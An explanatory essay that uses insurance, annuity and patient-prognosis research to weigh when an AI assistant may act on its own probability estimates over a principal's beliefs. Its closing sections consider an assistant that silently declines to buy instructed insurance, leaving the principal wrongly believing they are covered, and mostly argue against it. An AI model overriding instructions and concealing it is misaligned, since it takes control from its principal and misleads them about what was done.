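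## Evidence from insurance on how much apparent risk aversion is misinformation

Economists who estimate risk aversion from insurance purchases usually assume that buyers know what they are buying. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, examined how much that assumption matters at an American firm with more than 50,000 employees. They linked records of each employee's health plan and medical claims to some employees' answers to a survey about the plans. The dollar figures that follow are from this working paper and may differ from those in the journal article of the same name (Handel and Kolstad 2015). The article's abstract gives no dollar amounts, but it reports that the survey measures still predict choices and change the estimates of risk aversion.

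### Two plans with the same doctors

The firm offered two main plans. The fuller plan paid for all care within its network of doctors and hospitals. Under the other, a high-deductible plan, a family paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills each year, then 10% of the rest, up to a total of $6,250. The firm put $3,750 into a savings account for families who chose this plan. Compared with the fuller plan, it left a family that needed no care $3,750 better off and a family with very large bills $2,500 worse off. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments.

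Only 11% of employees chose the high-deductible plan in 2011, and 17% did in 2012. Handel and Kolstad calculate that 60% would have been better off in it in 2011 if they had made typical tax-free contributions to the savings account, and 35% if they had contributed nothing. About half the employees earned at least $125,000, so a $2,500 loss would have ruined few of them.

The baseline model explains these choices by risk aversion. Handel and Kolstad used each family's past diagnoses, prescriptions and bills to estimate the probabilities of different medical costs in the coming year, then worked out what the family would pay under each plan. They assumed that families knew these probabilities and chose the plan with the higher expected utility, apart from some random variation in taste. The utility function was

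u(x) = −e^(−γx)/γ

where γ measures risk aversion. To make γ easier to interpret, they converted it into a bet with a 50% chance of winning $1,000 and a 50% chance of losing X. The bet is just acceptable when

½e^(−1000γ) + ½e^(γX) = 1

In the baseline model, the risk-aversion coefficient γ averages 0.0016. At that level, the typical employee would refuse a 50-50 bet to win $1,000 if the possible loss were more than $367, while a risk-neutral person would accept any loss up to $1,000.

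Someone with this γ would be extraordinarily cautious, paying about $48,000 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $50,000 in a flood. More likely, the estimate of γ includes the effect of something other than risk aversion.

One possible explanation is inertia. Employees who did nothing stayed in their existing plan, which for most of them was the fuller one, since the firm had introduced the alternative only in 2009. New employees had no existing plan. Handel and Kolstad compared 2,339 of them with similar longer-serving employees and estimated that the longer-serving group acted as though switching plans would cost them about $2,400. Including inertia in the model raises the acceptable loss to $812.

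### Adding the survey answers

In early 2012, a few months after employees had chosen their plans, the firm's insurance administrator sent the survey to 4,500 of them. A third had been in the high-deductible plan for at least a year, a third had just joined it, and a third were in the plan with fuller coverage. In all, 1,661 replied, and Handel and Kolstad weighted the answers to match the whole workforce.

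The multiple-choice questions covered the high-deductible plan's financial terms, whether the two plans offered the same doctors, and how much the household's medical care had cost in 2011. Employees also estimated how many hours a year they would spend on bills and other paperwork in the high-deductible plan, and said how much they minded spending that time.

Many employees knew very little about the plan they had turned down. Only 27% of the weighted sample knew that plan's deductible. 35% knew that both plans had the same doctors, while 12% thought the fuller plan had more and 47% weren't sure. Of those who knew the doctors were the same, 23% chose the high-deductible plan, compared with 6% of those who thought the fuller plan had more. Only 37% picked the right range for their own medical costs in the previous year, although about 80% were at least somewhat confident in their estimate.

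The full model converts these answers into money. If a family in the high-deductible plan has out-of-pocket costs of s, it values its position at

x = W − P − s + βZ

plus the allowance for inertia and a random term. W is the family's wealth and P is the plan's premium, which is negative here because the firm paid families to join. Z is 1 if the person has a certain misconception and 0 otherwise. β is how much that misconception changes the value they place on the high-deductible plan, compared with a well-informed colleague. The model has several terms like βZ, one for each type of answer.

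| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Choices and medical claims only | $367 |
| Inertia | $812 |
| Inertia and knowledge of own medical costs | $852 |
| Inertia and beliefs about doctors | $890 |
| Inertia and expected paperwork | $891 |
| Inertia and knowledge of the plan's financial terms | $895 |
| Inertia and all the survey measures | $913 |
| All the survey measures, without inertia | $914 |

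The paper's introduction gives $913, but its results table gives $920, the figure implied by the estimated γ. On either figure, the average employee is close to risk-neutral, and most of the risk aversion estimated in the baseline model has disappeared.

It is harder to determine how much of that caution was misinformation. Adding the survey measures raises the estimated acceptable loss by only about $100 if the model already accounts for inertia, but by nearly $550 if it doesn't. Inertia and misinformation overlap because someone who never looks into a new plan will stay where they are and also know little about the alternative. The results suggest that risk aversion explains much less than the baseline model implies, but they don't show how to divide the rest between inertia and misinformation.

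Even the full model's estimate is a poor guide to decisions with much larger stakes. Its γ implies that a person would pay about $18,000 for the flood cover, over seven times the expected loss.

### Which mistakes were about odds

The question about medical costs comes closest to measuring a mistake about odds, and it made the least difference. Adding it alone raised the acceptable loss from $812 to $852, within the margin of error of the $812 estimate. In the full model, people who overestimated their past costs valued the high-deductible plan $63 more than people who estimated them correctly. People who expect large bills should instead want fuller cover, but the $63 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

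This is weak evidence that beliefs about odds don't matter, since Handel and Kolstad never asked people for a probability. They asked about last year's costs because they thought questions about next year's would be harder to answer. A person can know exactly what they spent last year and still misjudge the chance of a serious illness.

The largest single effect came from the false belief that the fuller plan offered more doctors. People who believed this valued the high-deductible plan $2,267 less than people who knew that the doctors were the same. (The paper gives the figure as $2,326 and $2,363 elsewhere.) An assistant could correct this belief by checking the plan's documents, without relying on anyone's disputed estimate of a probability.

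People who misunderstand the deductible are mistaken about outcomes. A family may know its chance of needing a $10,000 operation but not how much of the bill it would have to pay. In focus groups at the firm, many employees overestimated the most they could lose by choosing the high-deductible plan.

How much paperwork deters people from a plan depends on how many hours they expect it to take and how much they dislike it. Among people who strongly disliked such tasks, each expected hour reduced the value they placed on the high-deductible plan by about $139. Of the members of the fuller plan, 29% expected the high-deductible plan to take more than 20 hours a year, compared with only 6% of people already in the high-deductible plan. The fuller-plan members' forecasts were probably too high, although people who need a lot of care or hate paperwork may also have avoided the high-deductible plan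 for good reason. An assistant using belief correction would replace the expected hours with a better estimate and leave the person's dislike of paperwork unchanged.

### Frictions that affect the choice but not the outcome

Handel and Kolstad call a lack of information about the plans an "information friction". They distinguish it from factors such as medical costs and risk aversion, which affect both which plan a person chooses and how well off they are in it. A false belief about a plan's doctors affects only the choice, because the doctors are the same whatever the person believes.

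Suppose a family has an equal chance of having no medical bills or very large ones. The high-deductible plan would leave it either $3,750 better off or $2,500 worse off, an average gain of $625. The family is risk-neutral, but it mistakenly thinks the fuller plan has more doctors and values this at $2,267, so it rejects the high-deductible plan. An observer who assumes the family is well informed will conclude that it is risk-averse, with an acceptable loss of at most about $884 in the $1,000 bet, and will predict that moving it to the high-deductible plan would harm it. In fact, the family would gain $625 on average and keep the same doctors.

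The firm withdrew the fuller plan in 2013. Handel and Kolstad estimated how this would affect the employees who had chosen that plan. They set the effects of the survey answers to zero when calculating welfare. If these employees were risk-neutral, they would lose $726 on average, because their expected medical bills exceeded what the firm paid them. Exposure to risk adds $511 to this loss in the baseline model, $148 in the model with inertia but no survey answers, and $62 in the full model.

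The $726 figure is a reason for an assistant that finds a mistake in its principal's reasoning not to assume that the resulting choice was wrong. By these estimates, about three-quarters of the people in the fuller plan would have been worse off in the other plan even if they had been indifferent to risk. Many of them knew little about the other plan but had still picked the one that was better for them.

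The differences in estimated risk aversion could still affect the firm's decision. One reason for the switch was to discourage wasteful care by making employees pay more of the cost. Whether this is worth the added risk depends on how strongly medical spending responds to price, which economists measure by an elasticity, roughly the percentage fall in spending for each 1% rise in price. If all the care that people give up is wasteful, the switch is justified at an elasticity of at least 0.178 in the full model and 0.280 in the baseline model. A widely cited estimate from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, 0.18, is just high enough to justify the switch in the full model but not in the baseline model. But if people value the care they give up at the price they would have paid for it, the full model's threshold rises to 0.258, and an elasticity of 0.18 doesn't justify the switch in either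 model.

All these welfare figures exclude the extra paperwork, on the assumption that it is imaginary. If it is real, someone who strongly dislikes it and spends eight more hours on it each year loses the equivalent of about $1,110. For that person, including the paperwork changes the welfare figure far more than the choice between $62 and $148 as the cost of exposure to risk.

Correcting many people's mistakes at once can also change the prices they face. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2015), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, point out that better-informed people choose plans that more closely match how much care they need. If healthy people leave the plan with more coverage, its average cost and price rise, which drives more people out. In their analysis of data from a large firm, policies that reduced information frictions made the market almost completely unravel and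 left people worse off overall. Payments that compensate plans for taking sicker members prevented much of the damage. A regulator or a company that advises millions of people has to account for this effect, though an assistant with one principal can ignore it.

### Did the answers measure what people believed when they chose?

The survey came after the choice, so some people may have adjusted their answers to justify the plan they already had. Handel and Kolstad can't rule this out, but they give several reasons to doubt that it was common. Members of the fuller plan mostly answered "not sure" to questions about the high-deductible plan's financial terms, an answer that doesn't justify their choice. 71% of them also knew that money in the savings account carries over from year to year, which is an advantage of the plan they had rejected.

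These replies are less convincing for the question about doctors, which produced the largest effect, because believing that the fuller plan has more doctors is a reason to choose it. About 14% of people in the fuller plan held this belief, compared with 3% of established members of the high-deductible plan and 4% of new ones. The false belief may have led people to choose the fuller plan, but people who had already chosen it may also have given this answer to justify their choice. People who thought the high-deductible plan had more doctors valued that plan about $594 less than people who knew there was no difference. That belief seems unlikely to have put them off the plan, so their answer may be a sign of general confusion.

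Risk aversion could also cause the ignorance. An employee who hates financial risk might rule out any plan with a high deductible and never read about it. Handel and Kolstad would then attribute the choice to missing information, although the employee would choose the same plan if fully informed. To separate the two explanations, they assume that risk aversion is unrelated to what people know, after controlling for age, sex and income. They estimate risk aversion from the choices of well-informed people and apply the estimates to everyone else. They acknowledge that if poorly informed people are more risk-averse, the results overstate the effect of the frictions.

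They also checked that adding irrelevant facts, such as the number of the building where somebody works, generally didn't change the estimates. This makes it less likely that the model would respond to any extra information, but it doesn't show whether the belief or the choice came first. A better test would be to tell a random half of the employees, before they chose, that both plans had the same doctors, and see how many more of them took the high-deductible plan.

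### When misinformation hides caution

At this firm, correcting for misinformation made people look less risk-averse, because most of the misconceptions favoured the safer plan. Handel and Kolstad note that the bias could be in the opposite direction elsewhere, depending on the plans and on what people know about each. Suppose a cautious family joins a high-deductible plan because it thinks the deductible is lower than it is. An observer who assumes that the family knew the deductible would conclude that it doesn't mind risk.

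Annuities may be a real example of mistaken beliefs that look like risk preferences. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, so it insures against outliving one's savings. Economists have long been puzzled that so few people buy one. Perhaps people aren't worried about running out of money, but they may also underestimate how long they will live.

These expectations are easier to study than beliefs about health plans because the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, asks people for the percent chance that they will live to a given age. Manski defends this kind of question. *What matters for annuity demand* (Arapakis and Wettstein, 2023) fitted a survival curve to each of 32,179 sets of answers from people aged 55 to 65, then compared the curves with death rates for people of the same age, sex, race, education and generation. People aged 55 to 59 underestimated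 their remaining life by an average of 1.6 years, with women underestimating it by 2.5 years and men by 0.9.

An error of this size could easily stop someone from buying an annuity. Suppose an annuity pays $10,000 a year and, ignoring interest, costs $8,000 more than the average buyer will get back. A well-informed person should buy it if protection against outliving their savings is worth at least $8,000 to them. Someone who underestimates their life expectancy by 1.6 years thinks it will pay $16,000 less, so they will buy it only if the protection is worth at least $24,000 to them. An observer who assumes they know their life expectancy will underestimate how much they fear running out of money.

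O'Dea and Sturrock (2023), in *Survival Pessimism and the Demand for Annuities*, modelled demand for annuities when insurers set prices by actual survival rates but customers may misjudge their own chances of survival. According to Arapakis and Wettstein, this work suggests that pessimism can substantially reduce demand, and may matter about as much as real differences in how long people live.

Arapakis and Wettstein's own evidence on who holds an annuity suggests a much smaller effect. An extra year of actual life expectancy is associated with a 0.20 percentage point higher chance of owning one. Being one year less pessimistic is associated with an increase of only 0.023 points, and this result is only marginally significant. Taken literally, it implies that removing the whole 1.6-year error would raise ownership by less than 0.04 points, from a base of 8.8%. When they looked at the share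 of wealth held in annuities and controlled for health, pessimism still had a marginally significant effect, but actual life expectancy had no significant effect.

Measurement error may partly explain why the effect of pessimism looks small. Each survival curve is estimated from two answers and an assumption about the chance of reaching 110. If people round or guess, the curve will often differ from what they believe, which would normally make the link between belief and choice look weaker than it is. The estimates of actual life expectancy contain less of this noise because they rely on death rates for large groups. O'Dea and Sturrock's model may instead overstate the effect of pessimism, because it assumes that people act on their stated beliefs, and real customers may not.

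Stated survival beliefs also depend on what people have just read. In an online experiment, *Testing Methods to Enhance Longevity Awareness* found that explaining the risk of living a very long time changed people's answers, but describing average life expectancy did not. An assistant that asks its principal for a survival probability may therefore get different answers depending on how it introduces the question.

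People who expect to die earlier than official tables predict aren't always mistaken, either. For *Can We Help People Improve Their Life Expectancy Estimates?*, the Center for Retirement Research surveyed 2,204 American workers with retirement savings plans in early 2025. Most based their estimates mainly on the age at which their parents or other relatives had died. This can mislead people, because each generation has tended to live longer than the last. But a parent's early death from an inherited heart condition is evidence about how long their child will live, and tables based on sex, race and education leave it out.

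## Whether patients choose differently when told the odds

An assistant that corrects a principal's beliefs in effect predicts what the principal would choose on learning the true odds. Economists studying insurance mostly estimate that choice from a model, but doctors can observe it by giving patients the odds and seeing what they decide. If belief correction predicts well, patients should switch when the true odds make another option better by their own values, and otherwise keep their original choice.

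### Optimism and the wish for life-extending treatment

In *Relationship between cancer patients' predictions of prognosis and their treatment preferences*, Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998) studied 917 adults with advanced lung cancer, or colon cancer that had spread to the liver, at five American teaching hospitals. The patients said whether they preferred treatment to extend their lives or to relieve pain and discomfort. Patients and doctors each estimated the patient's chance of living another six months. The doctors' estimates were quite accurate, but the patients' were too high.

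Patients who expected to live at least six months were more likely to want life-extending treatment than those who thought they had at least a 10% chance of dying sooner. The odds ratio was 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.8 to 3.7. If 30% of the less optimistic patients had wanted life-extending treatment, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 53% of the more optimistic patients did.

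The odds ratio was highest, at 8.5, among patients who put their chance of surviving above 90% when their doctors put it at 10% or less. On the same assumption, about 78% of these patients would have wanted life-extending treatment. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 3.0 to 24.0, so the percentage could be from 56% to 91%.

Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to undergo aggressive treatment, but they were no more likely to be alive after six months once Weeks and colleagues had adjusted for known differences in prognosis. These results do not by themselves show that false hope led patients to accept harsh treatment with no benefit, or that an assistant with the doctors' figures should have chosen comfort care for them.

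However, the association doesn't show that the belief caused the preference. A patient who badly wants to live may ask for every treatment and also talk herself into expecting to survive. Her values would then explain both her preference and her estimate, and correcting the estimate might not change her preference. Feeling physically strong could also make a patient more hopeful and more willing to endure treatment. Weeks and colleagues say only that patients' estimates "may influence their preferences".

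The choice should also depend on how much the treatment improves the chance of surviving six months, not on the chance itself, as in Miriam's decision about the flu vaccine. A patient who knows that she has a 10% chance of living six months with chemotherapy could still want it if she thinks she has no chance without it. Another patient could correctly expect a 95% chance and refuse because the drugs would add nothing. An assistant that corrected only the survival estimate could therefore miss a more important mistake about how much the treatment helps. The survival finding suggests that many patients were wrong about what aggressive treatment would achieve, but the evidence is weak because treatments were not assigned at random.

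### Asking the same patients before and after

Comparing a patient's answers before and after learning the odds avoids much of this difficulty, since people's values are unlikely to change during one interview. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) reports such a comparison for 287 of the 371 eligible patients at a geriatrics practice in Denver. The patients were at least 60 years old, with an average age of 77. Researchers asked them whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped.

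When asked about a cardiac arrest during an acute illness, 41% of patients initially wanted CPR. That fell to 22% after they learned that the chance of surviving to leave hospital was 10% to 17%. For a chronic illness with less than a year to live, the share who wanted CPR fell from 11% to 5% after they learned that the chance of survival was 0% to 5%.

This is roughly what belief correction would lead us to expect. Let p be the chance of surviving, B the value a patient places on surviving, and C the harm they expect from the attempt itself. Ignoring any pure risk attitude, they should want CPR when

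p × B > C, or equivalently p > C/B

so C/B is the lowest chance of survival at which CPR is worth it to them. Suppose one patient values survival at 100 units and counts the attempt as a loss of 20, while another counts it as a loss of 5. Both want CPR if they believe that 60% of patients survive. At a true chance of 15%, the first should refuse and the second should still accept.

The percentages fit this pattern, but they can't show that the right people switched. To show that, researchers would need to know each patient's original estimate and the lowest chance the patient would accept, and then check whether those two numbers predicted the second answer. There was also no comparison group. Some patients may have heard a low figure from a clinician, then the same question again, and taken this as a hint that they should refuse. They were also only imagining a cardiac arrest, and facing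 one may feel different.

According to Cardiovascular Business' *JME*, a news report on a study of hospital patients, the patients guessed on average that 60% of people survive CPR and leave hospital, but the actual figure is about 18%. The researchers also told them that only about 7% survive with good brain function. Nearly one in five said this would influence them to change their preference.

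Even an error this large need not change a patient's choice. Patients who had already decided against CPR had no reason to reconsider when they heard that it works less often than they thought. And wanting CPR at a 7% chance only requires valuing a good recovery at more than about 14 times the harm of the attempt, which isn't strange when the alternative is death. The 18% figure, unlike the 7% figure, includes survival with severe brain damage. An assistant that replaced 60% with 18% would therefore still be treating that outcome as equivalent to a full recovery, which many patients would not do.

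### Whether patients believe a forecast

Telling someone the odds can change their choice through their beliefs only if they believe what they hear. Between 2002 and 2008, researchers at several American cancer centres interviewed 590 patients whose cancer had spread and kept growing despite chemotherapy. Half of those with known dates of death lived less than 5.4 months. Only 17.6% of the patients remembered a doctor estimating how long they had left.

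About half the patients were willing to estimate how long they would live. The median estimate was 12 months among those who remembered a doctor's forecast and 48 months among the rest. After adjustment for age, race, religiousness and physical condition, remembering a forecast was associated with an estimate about 17 months shorter. Patients who expected to live longer were more likely to prefer life-prolonging care and less likely to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which agrees with the findings of Weeks and colleagues.

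Doctors often worry that a forecast will distress patients. Patients who remembered being given one were sadder on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for age, type of cancer and other characteristics. These patients were no more anxious and had equally good relationships with their doctors. This is only mildly reassuring, because doctors may give forecasts mainly to patients they expect to cope. Some of the patients most upset by a forecast may also have put it out of their minds, and so been counted as never having had one.

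Trials are better evidence of cause and effect, and their results are less encouraging. Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 1,780 patients in total. Most of the interventions did not improve patients' understanding of their prognosis, and even the reported improvements are uncertain because ten of the 13 studies had a high risk of bias.

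How patients receive the information seems to affect how well they understand it. In an American trial, 186 patients with colorectal or pancreatic cancer received either booklets and videos about chemotherapy or usual care. The materials had no effect on how many expected a cure, and optional information about survival didn't change patients' estimates of their life expectancy overall. In a trial with 207 patients in Australia and Canada, oncologists trained to use a booklet went through it with patients, who then took it home. The patients' understanding improved significantly, and the improvement was larger one to two weeks later. Dong and colleagues conclude that direct discussion works better than materials alone, although the studies differed in too many other ways to prove it.

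Patients can also appreciate information without learning much from it. In *Decision aids for second-line palliative chemotherapy*, a randomised trial, most patients with advanced cancer welcomed detailed information on risks and benefits, and it did not appear to harm their well-being. But it didn't improve their knowledge or their perception of the risks.

Any test of belief correction has to ask what the person believes after being told the odds. Suppose an assistant tells its principal that a treatment works 10% of the time, and the principal still wants it. If the principal still believes the figure is 30%, the assistant has learnt very little about how they would choose at 10%, so it can't conclude that values explain the choice.

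### Knowledge and choices in trials of decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a medical decision, gives the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a 2024 review, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials involved 71 different decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement.

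People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who received usual care, and were 1.94 times as likely to understand the risks accurately. If 30 in 100 people understood the risks accurately without an aid, about 58 would with one. Cochrane rates the certainty of both findings as high.

The effects on choices are smaller and less consistent. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), an earlier edition of the review, found that people with an aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 12% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. However, AusDoc's *Prostate cancer decision aids ‘make no difference’* reports a separate analysis of 19 trials with more than 12,700 men, in which the aids made men less conflicted about the decision but did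 not affect whether they chose screening. When researchers pooled trials with people considering elective surgery, users of decision support were 0.97 times as likely as others to choose the invasive treatment, with a 95% interval of 0.90 to 1.04, a range that includes no effect.

The average choice can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose 50 of 100 men plan to have the prostate test. After reading a decision aid, 15 of them learn that they had overestimated the test's benefits and decide against it, while 15 of the other 50 learn that they had underestimated the benefits and decide to have it. The total is still 50, but 30 men have changed their minds in the direction that belief correction would predict. Researchers who want to know whether better information leads to better choices should check whether each person's choice fits that person's values.

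Cochrane found that, in 21 trials with 9,377 participants, people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. This is the most relevant result for belief correction, but Cochrane is only moderately confident in it because only these 21 of its 209 trials contributed. Also, where a trial counts only well-informed choices as matches, better knowledge can raise the number of matches without anyone choosing differently.

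These trials also didn't hold values fixed. The aids told people the odds and helped them think about what they wanted, so either could explain a better match between their values and their choices. An assistant that corrects silently changes only the probabilities. Its principal may therefore benefit less than people who used a decision aid, having had no chance to reconsider how much pain or extra time matters to them.

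Explaining the odds to patients may not take long. Consultations in which clinicians used a decision aid lasted only 1.5 minutes longer on average, and people who used aids regretted their decisions no more than others did. If a principal is awake and willing to talk, an assistant can rarely claim that it had no time to explain the figures.

### Patients who learn the odds and keep their choice

Some people choose the same thing at the true odds because it is still worth it to them. The patient who would accept CPR at any chance above 5% is one of them. An assistant that knew her threshold would make the right choice for her without saying anything, but one that guessed it from the average patient would refuse CPR on her behalf. It would make the same mistake with the 22% in Denver who still wanted CPR after hearing the figures.

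A choice may also depend on something that the odds don't affect. Mead, O'Keeffe and colleagues (1995), in *What factors influence patient preferences regarding cardiopulmonary resuscitation?*, interviewed 180 patients, 86 of them aged 70 or over. The most important consideration for the older group was to avoid burdening their families. Someone who refuses CPR for this reason may know exactly how often it works. If an assistant assumed that this person was too pessimistic about CPR and chose it for them, it would be treating a value as a mistaken belief.

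Belief correction has the most trouble with patients who accept a fact but not what it implies. Dong and colleagues describe a trial of early palliative care (care for symptoms and quality of life) with 151 lung cancer patients. After 12 weeks, 22.2% of the patients who received it thought their cancer was curable, compared with 39.5% of the others. Yet the two groups' views about the goals of their treatment did not differ significantly. Some cancer patients know they can't be cured and still believe chemotherapy is meant to get rid of all their cancer.

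Having set the chance of a cure close to zero, an assistant would naturally value chemotherapy only for the extra time and relief it might bring, and perhaps decline it. The patient might still ask for chemotherapy after hearing the same fact. The assistant's answer is what a consistent person with her values would choose, which may be a good reason to recommend it. But it doesn't reliably predict what she would say if somebody told her the truth, and an assistant shouldn't present it to her family as if it did. It would do better to explain what the chemotherapy is for, because her request depends on her belief about that.

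### Patients who reject the figures

Others hear the evidence and don't accept it. Among the 590 cancer patients, 104 remembered a doctor's forecast, and the median they recalled was 6 months. The 69 of these who also gave their own estimate expected a median of 12 months. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a patient given a forecast of 6 months can live for a year. But of the 252 patients who gave an estimate and whose date of death the researchers knew, 86.5% had expected to live longer than they did.

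True figures may even make some people more optimistic. In the American trial of booklets and videos, patients with pancreatic cancer became more realistic about their life expectancy, while those with colorectal cancer seemed to become less realistic. Dong and colleagues suggest that the statistics may have caused this, because 10% to 20% of people with advanced colorectal cancer live more than five years. A patient who reads this may remember the survivors and expect to be one of them. The booklets and videos had no effect overall, so this finding from part of the trial could be due to chance.

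For a patient like this, "what she would choose if informed" has two meanings. If being informed means having heard the figures, she would choose as she does now, because she already has and thinks they don't apply to her. If it means believing the figures, she might choose comfort care. Silent correction relies on the second meaning, so the assistant can't defend it as merely saving her a conversation, because that conversation would end with her asking for the treatment.

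If the assistant corrects silently, it also never learns why she rejects the figure. She may be in denial, or she may have some grounds for thinking herself an exception, such as having responded to an earlier drug far better than her doctors expected. By asking, the assistant can tell which is the case, and if she does have grounds, it may need to correct its own estimate.

### Patients who do not want to know

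Of the 590 cancer patients, 71% said they would want to hear how long they had left if their doctor knew. It is hard to learn how people who don't want to hear this would choose if they knew the odds, partly because they can avoid studies that would tell them. Studies that announce the figures in advance therefore mostly describe people who are willing to hear them. *Patients’ Preferences for Information About the Benefits and Risks*, a Dutch study of patients facing second-line chemotherapy, took account of this when recruiting. Patients were told that the study was about involving their opinions in treatment, but not that it could include detailed survival figures.

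Silent correction looks most attractive when a patient has declined to hear the odds. The assistant can use the best available probability, and the patient keeps any comfort or hope that comes from not knowing it. But the assistant's decisions can reveal the odds. A patient whose assistant cancels her next course of chemotherapy will probably guess why. She also hasn't necessarily agreed that someone else should act on a number she declined to hear. She may want her treatment to continue as though the outlook were better, or she may be glad for someone else to handle the figures. Mead and colleagues found that older patients were more willing than younger ones to leave the decision about CPR to the doctor.

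An assistant can ask which of these she wants without revealing anything. It can also find her threshold by asking whether she would want CPR if it saved half of patients, one in five, or one in twenty. If she would want it at one in five but not at one in twenty, and the evidence supports a survival rate of 2%, the assistant can decline CPR by a rule she chose. The questions need to cover a wide range so that she can't work out her own chances from them. A very frightened patient may not want to answer even these.

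Her wish not to know may also change. In a trial of 460 patients with advanced cancer in China, included in Dong and colleagues' review, nurses assessed how ready each patient was to hear about their prognosis and encouraged those who were ready to discuss it with their doctors. Between two and five months before death, patients in this programme had about twice the odds of understanding their prognosis accurately. An assistant that treated a refusal in January as permanent might still be withholding the prognosis in March from a patient who by then wanted to hear it.

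## When an assistant may act on its own probabilities

Suppose the risk-neutral principal who believes there is a 10% chance of a flood tells their assistant to buy full cover for $4,000. The assistant has studied the flood maps and thinks the chance is 5%. The cover is worth $5,000 to the principal if they are right, and $2,500 if the assistant is. The assistant has at least five options, compared with the two in De Font-Reaulx's question about the mistaken smoker, where an AI could serve either what the person wants or what they would want with accurate beliefs.

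### Five courses of action

The assistant can buy the policy as instructed. It can tell the principal that the evidence supports 5% and ask whether they still want the policy. It can leave the policy unbought, with or without telling the principal. It can also refuse to handle the purchase and leave the principal to call the insurer. The table shows what each of the three views seems to permit.

| Course | Correct the beliefs, keep the values | Leave the odds to the person | Doubt that beliefs and values separate |
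|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | Only if the principal's estimate may be right | Yes | Yes, once the principal has the facts |
| Tell them the odds and ask again | Yes, if there is time | Yes, without pressing them | Yes |
| Correct and disclose | Yes | Only if they agreed to it earlier | Only if every plausible account of their caution gives the same answer |
| Correct silently | Only if telling them would do more harm than good | Only if they asked for silence | Hardly ever, since the principal can't challenge the assistant's account of their caution |
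| Step aside | Rarely, because the mistake stands | Yes, if they can still buy cover themselves | Yes, if they can still buy cover themselves |

The views differ most when the principal has been told the odds and still wants the insurance policy, or when nobody can reach the principal before the quote expires.

Human advisers can often decline to help. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán note in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help. Declining works for a client who can easily find another adviser, but less well for a principal whose AI system handles all their paperwork, because they may not manage to arrange cover themselves in time.

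When an assistant declines a policy on the basis of its own probabilities, its claim to respect the principal's values is much harder to defend if it doesn't tell the principal. That claim depends on a prediction that the principal would have turned the policy down had they known the odds. The studies of patients suggest that many people keep their choice after hearing the odds, so the prediction may be wrong. If the assistant discloses what it did, the principal can correct it and buy the policy after all; otherwise the assistant never finds out.

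If the assistant doesn't buy the insurance it was told to buy and says nothing, the principal will also wrongly believe they are insured. They may spend savings they would otherwise have kept for repairs, or ignore an offer of full cover for $2,000, which would be worth taking even at 5%. Informed-preference theories discount choices that rest on false beliefs, and here the assistant caused the false belief.

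Clatterbuck and colleagues use Gabriel and colleagues' definition of alignment, under which an AI assistant should benefit its user, leave the user in control and behave as the user expects. They point out that these aims can conflict. An assistant that silently corrects for a user's mistaken beliefs may benefit the user, but only by taking control from the user and behaving in ways the user doesn't expect.

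If a principal says "sort out my insurance" and has no view about floods, an assistant that uses flood maps to choose a policy is doing what they asked, and it needn't report every probability it looked up. But if the assistant knows the principal has a view and sets that view aside, it is hard to defend not telling them.

### When the principal may be right

The assistant's 5% could also be wrong. For a risk-neutral principal, buying at $4,000 pays if the chance of a flood is above 4,000/50,000, or 8%. Let w be the weight that the assistant gives to the principal's estimate, with the rest going to its own. It should buy if

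10w + 5(1 − w) ≥ 8

which means that w must be at least 0.6. The assistant should therefore buy the policy if the principal's estimate deserves at least 60% of the weight, for instance because they know the house. A more cautious principal needs less. The one with logarithmic utility believes 7.4% and should buy above about 5.9%, so a weight of 37% is enough.

Whether the principal's estimate deserves that weight depends on where it came from. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence and neither is biased, the usual method weights each by one over the square of its typical error. The principal's estimate then gets 60% if its typical error is about four-fifths of the assistant's. Somebody who has lived in a house for thirty years could well be that much more accurate than a map of the whole district. If the principal misread the same map the assistant is using, their estimate deserves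 no weight, since it contains no evidence that the assistant lacks.

Asking the principal why they believe 10% is better than averaging the two estimates. Suppose they mention that water came into the cellar last spring, and that houses that flood in a given year are three times as likely as others to have had water in the cellar the year before. The odds of a flood rise from 5:95 to 15:95, or about 13.6%, which is higher than any weighted average of 5% and 10%. The policy would be worth buying even if water in the cellar were only 1.7 times as common beforehand in houses that flood as in others.

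The value of asking can be worked out roughly. If the assistant is right, buying the policy wastes $1,500 on average. If the principal is right, not buying it costs them $1,000 on average. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that its own figure is the right one. Compared with following the instruction, leaving the policy unbought gains

0.9 × $1,500 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,250

If the principal's reasons would show who is right, asking for them gains 0.9 × $1,500 = $1,350, minus the cost of asking. That is $100 more than the assistant would gain by acting without asking, so it should ask unless doing so costs more than $100. Even if the chance of a flood is 10% a year, a day without cover costs only about $14 on average. If the assistant could get an answer within a day, it would have to be almost 99% sure of its own figure to justify not asking. The conversation might not settle the matter, but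 at 90% confidence a one-in-seven chance that it will is enough to justify the wait.

### Stakes and reversibility

If the quote expires tonight and the principal is asleep, the assistant has to consider which mistake would be easier to undo. If the insurer lets customers cancel within two weeks for a full refund, the assistant can buy the policy as instructed and explain the odds in the morning. The principal can then cancel without losing money, but if the assistant lets the quote expire, they may have to pay more for the same cover. Nobody can cancel an operation afterwards, so in medicine the same reasoning often favours waiting, if the patient's condition allows it.

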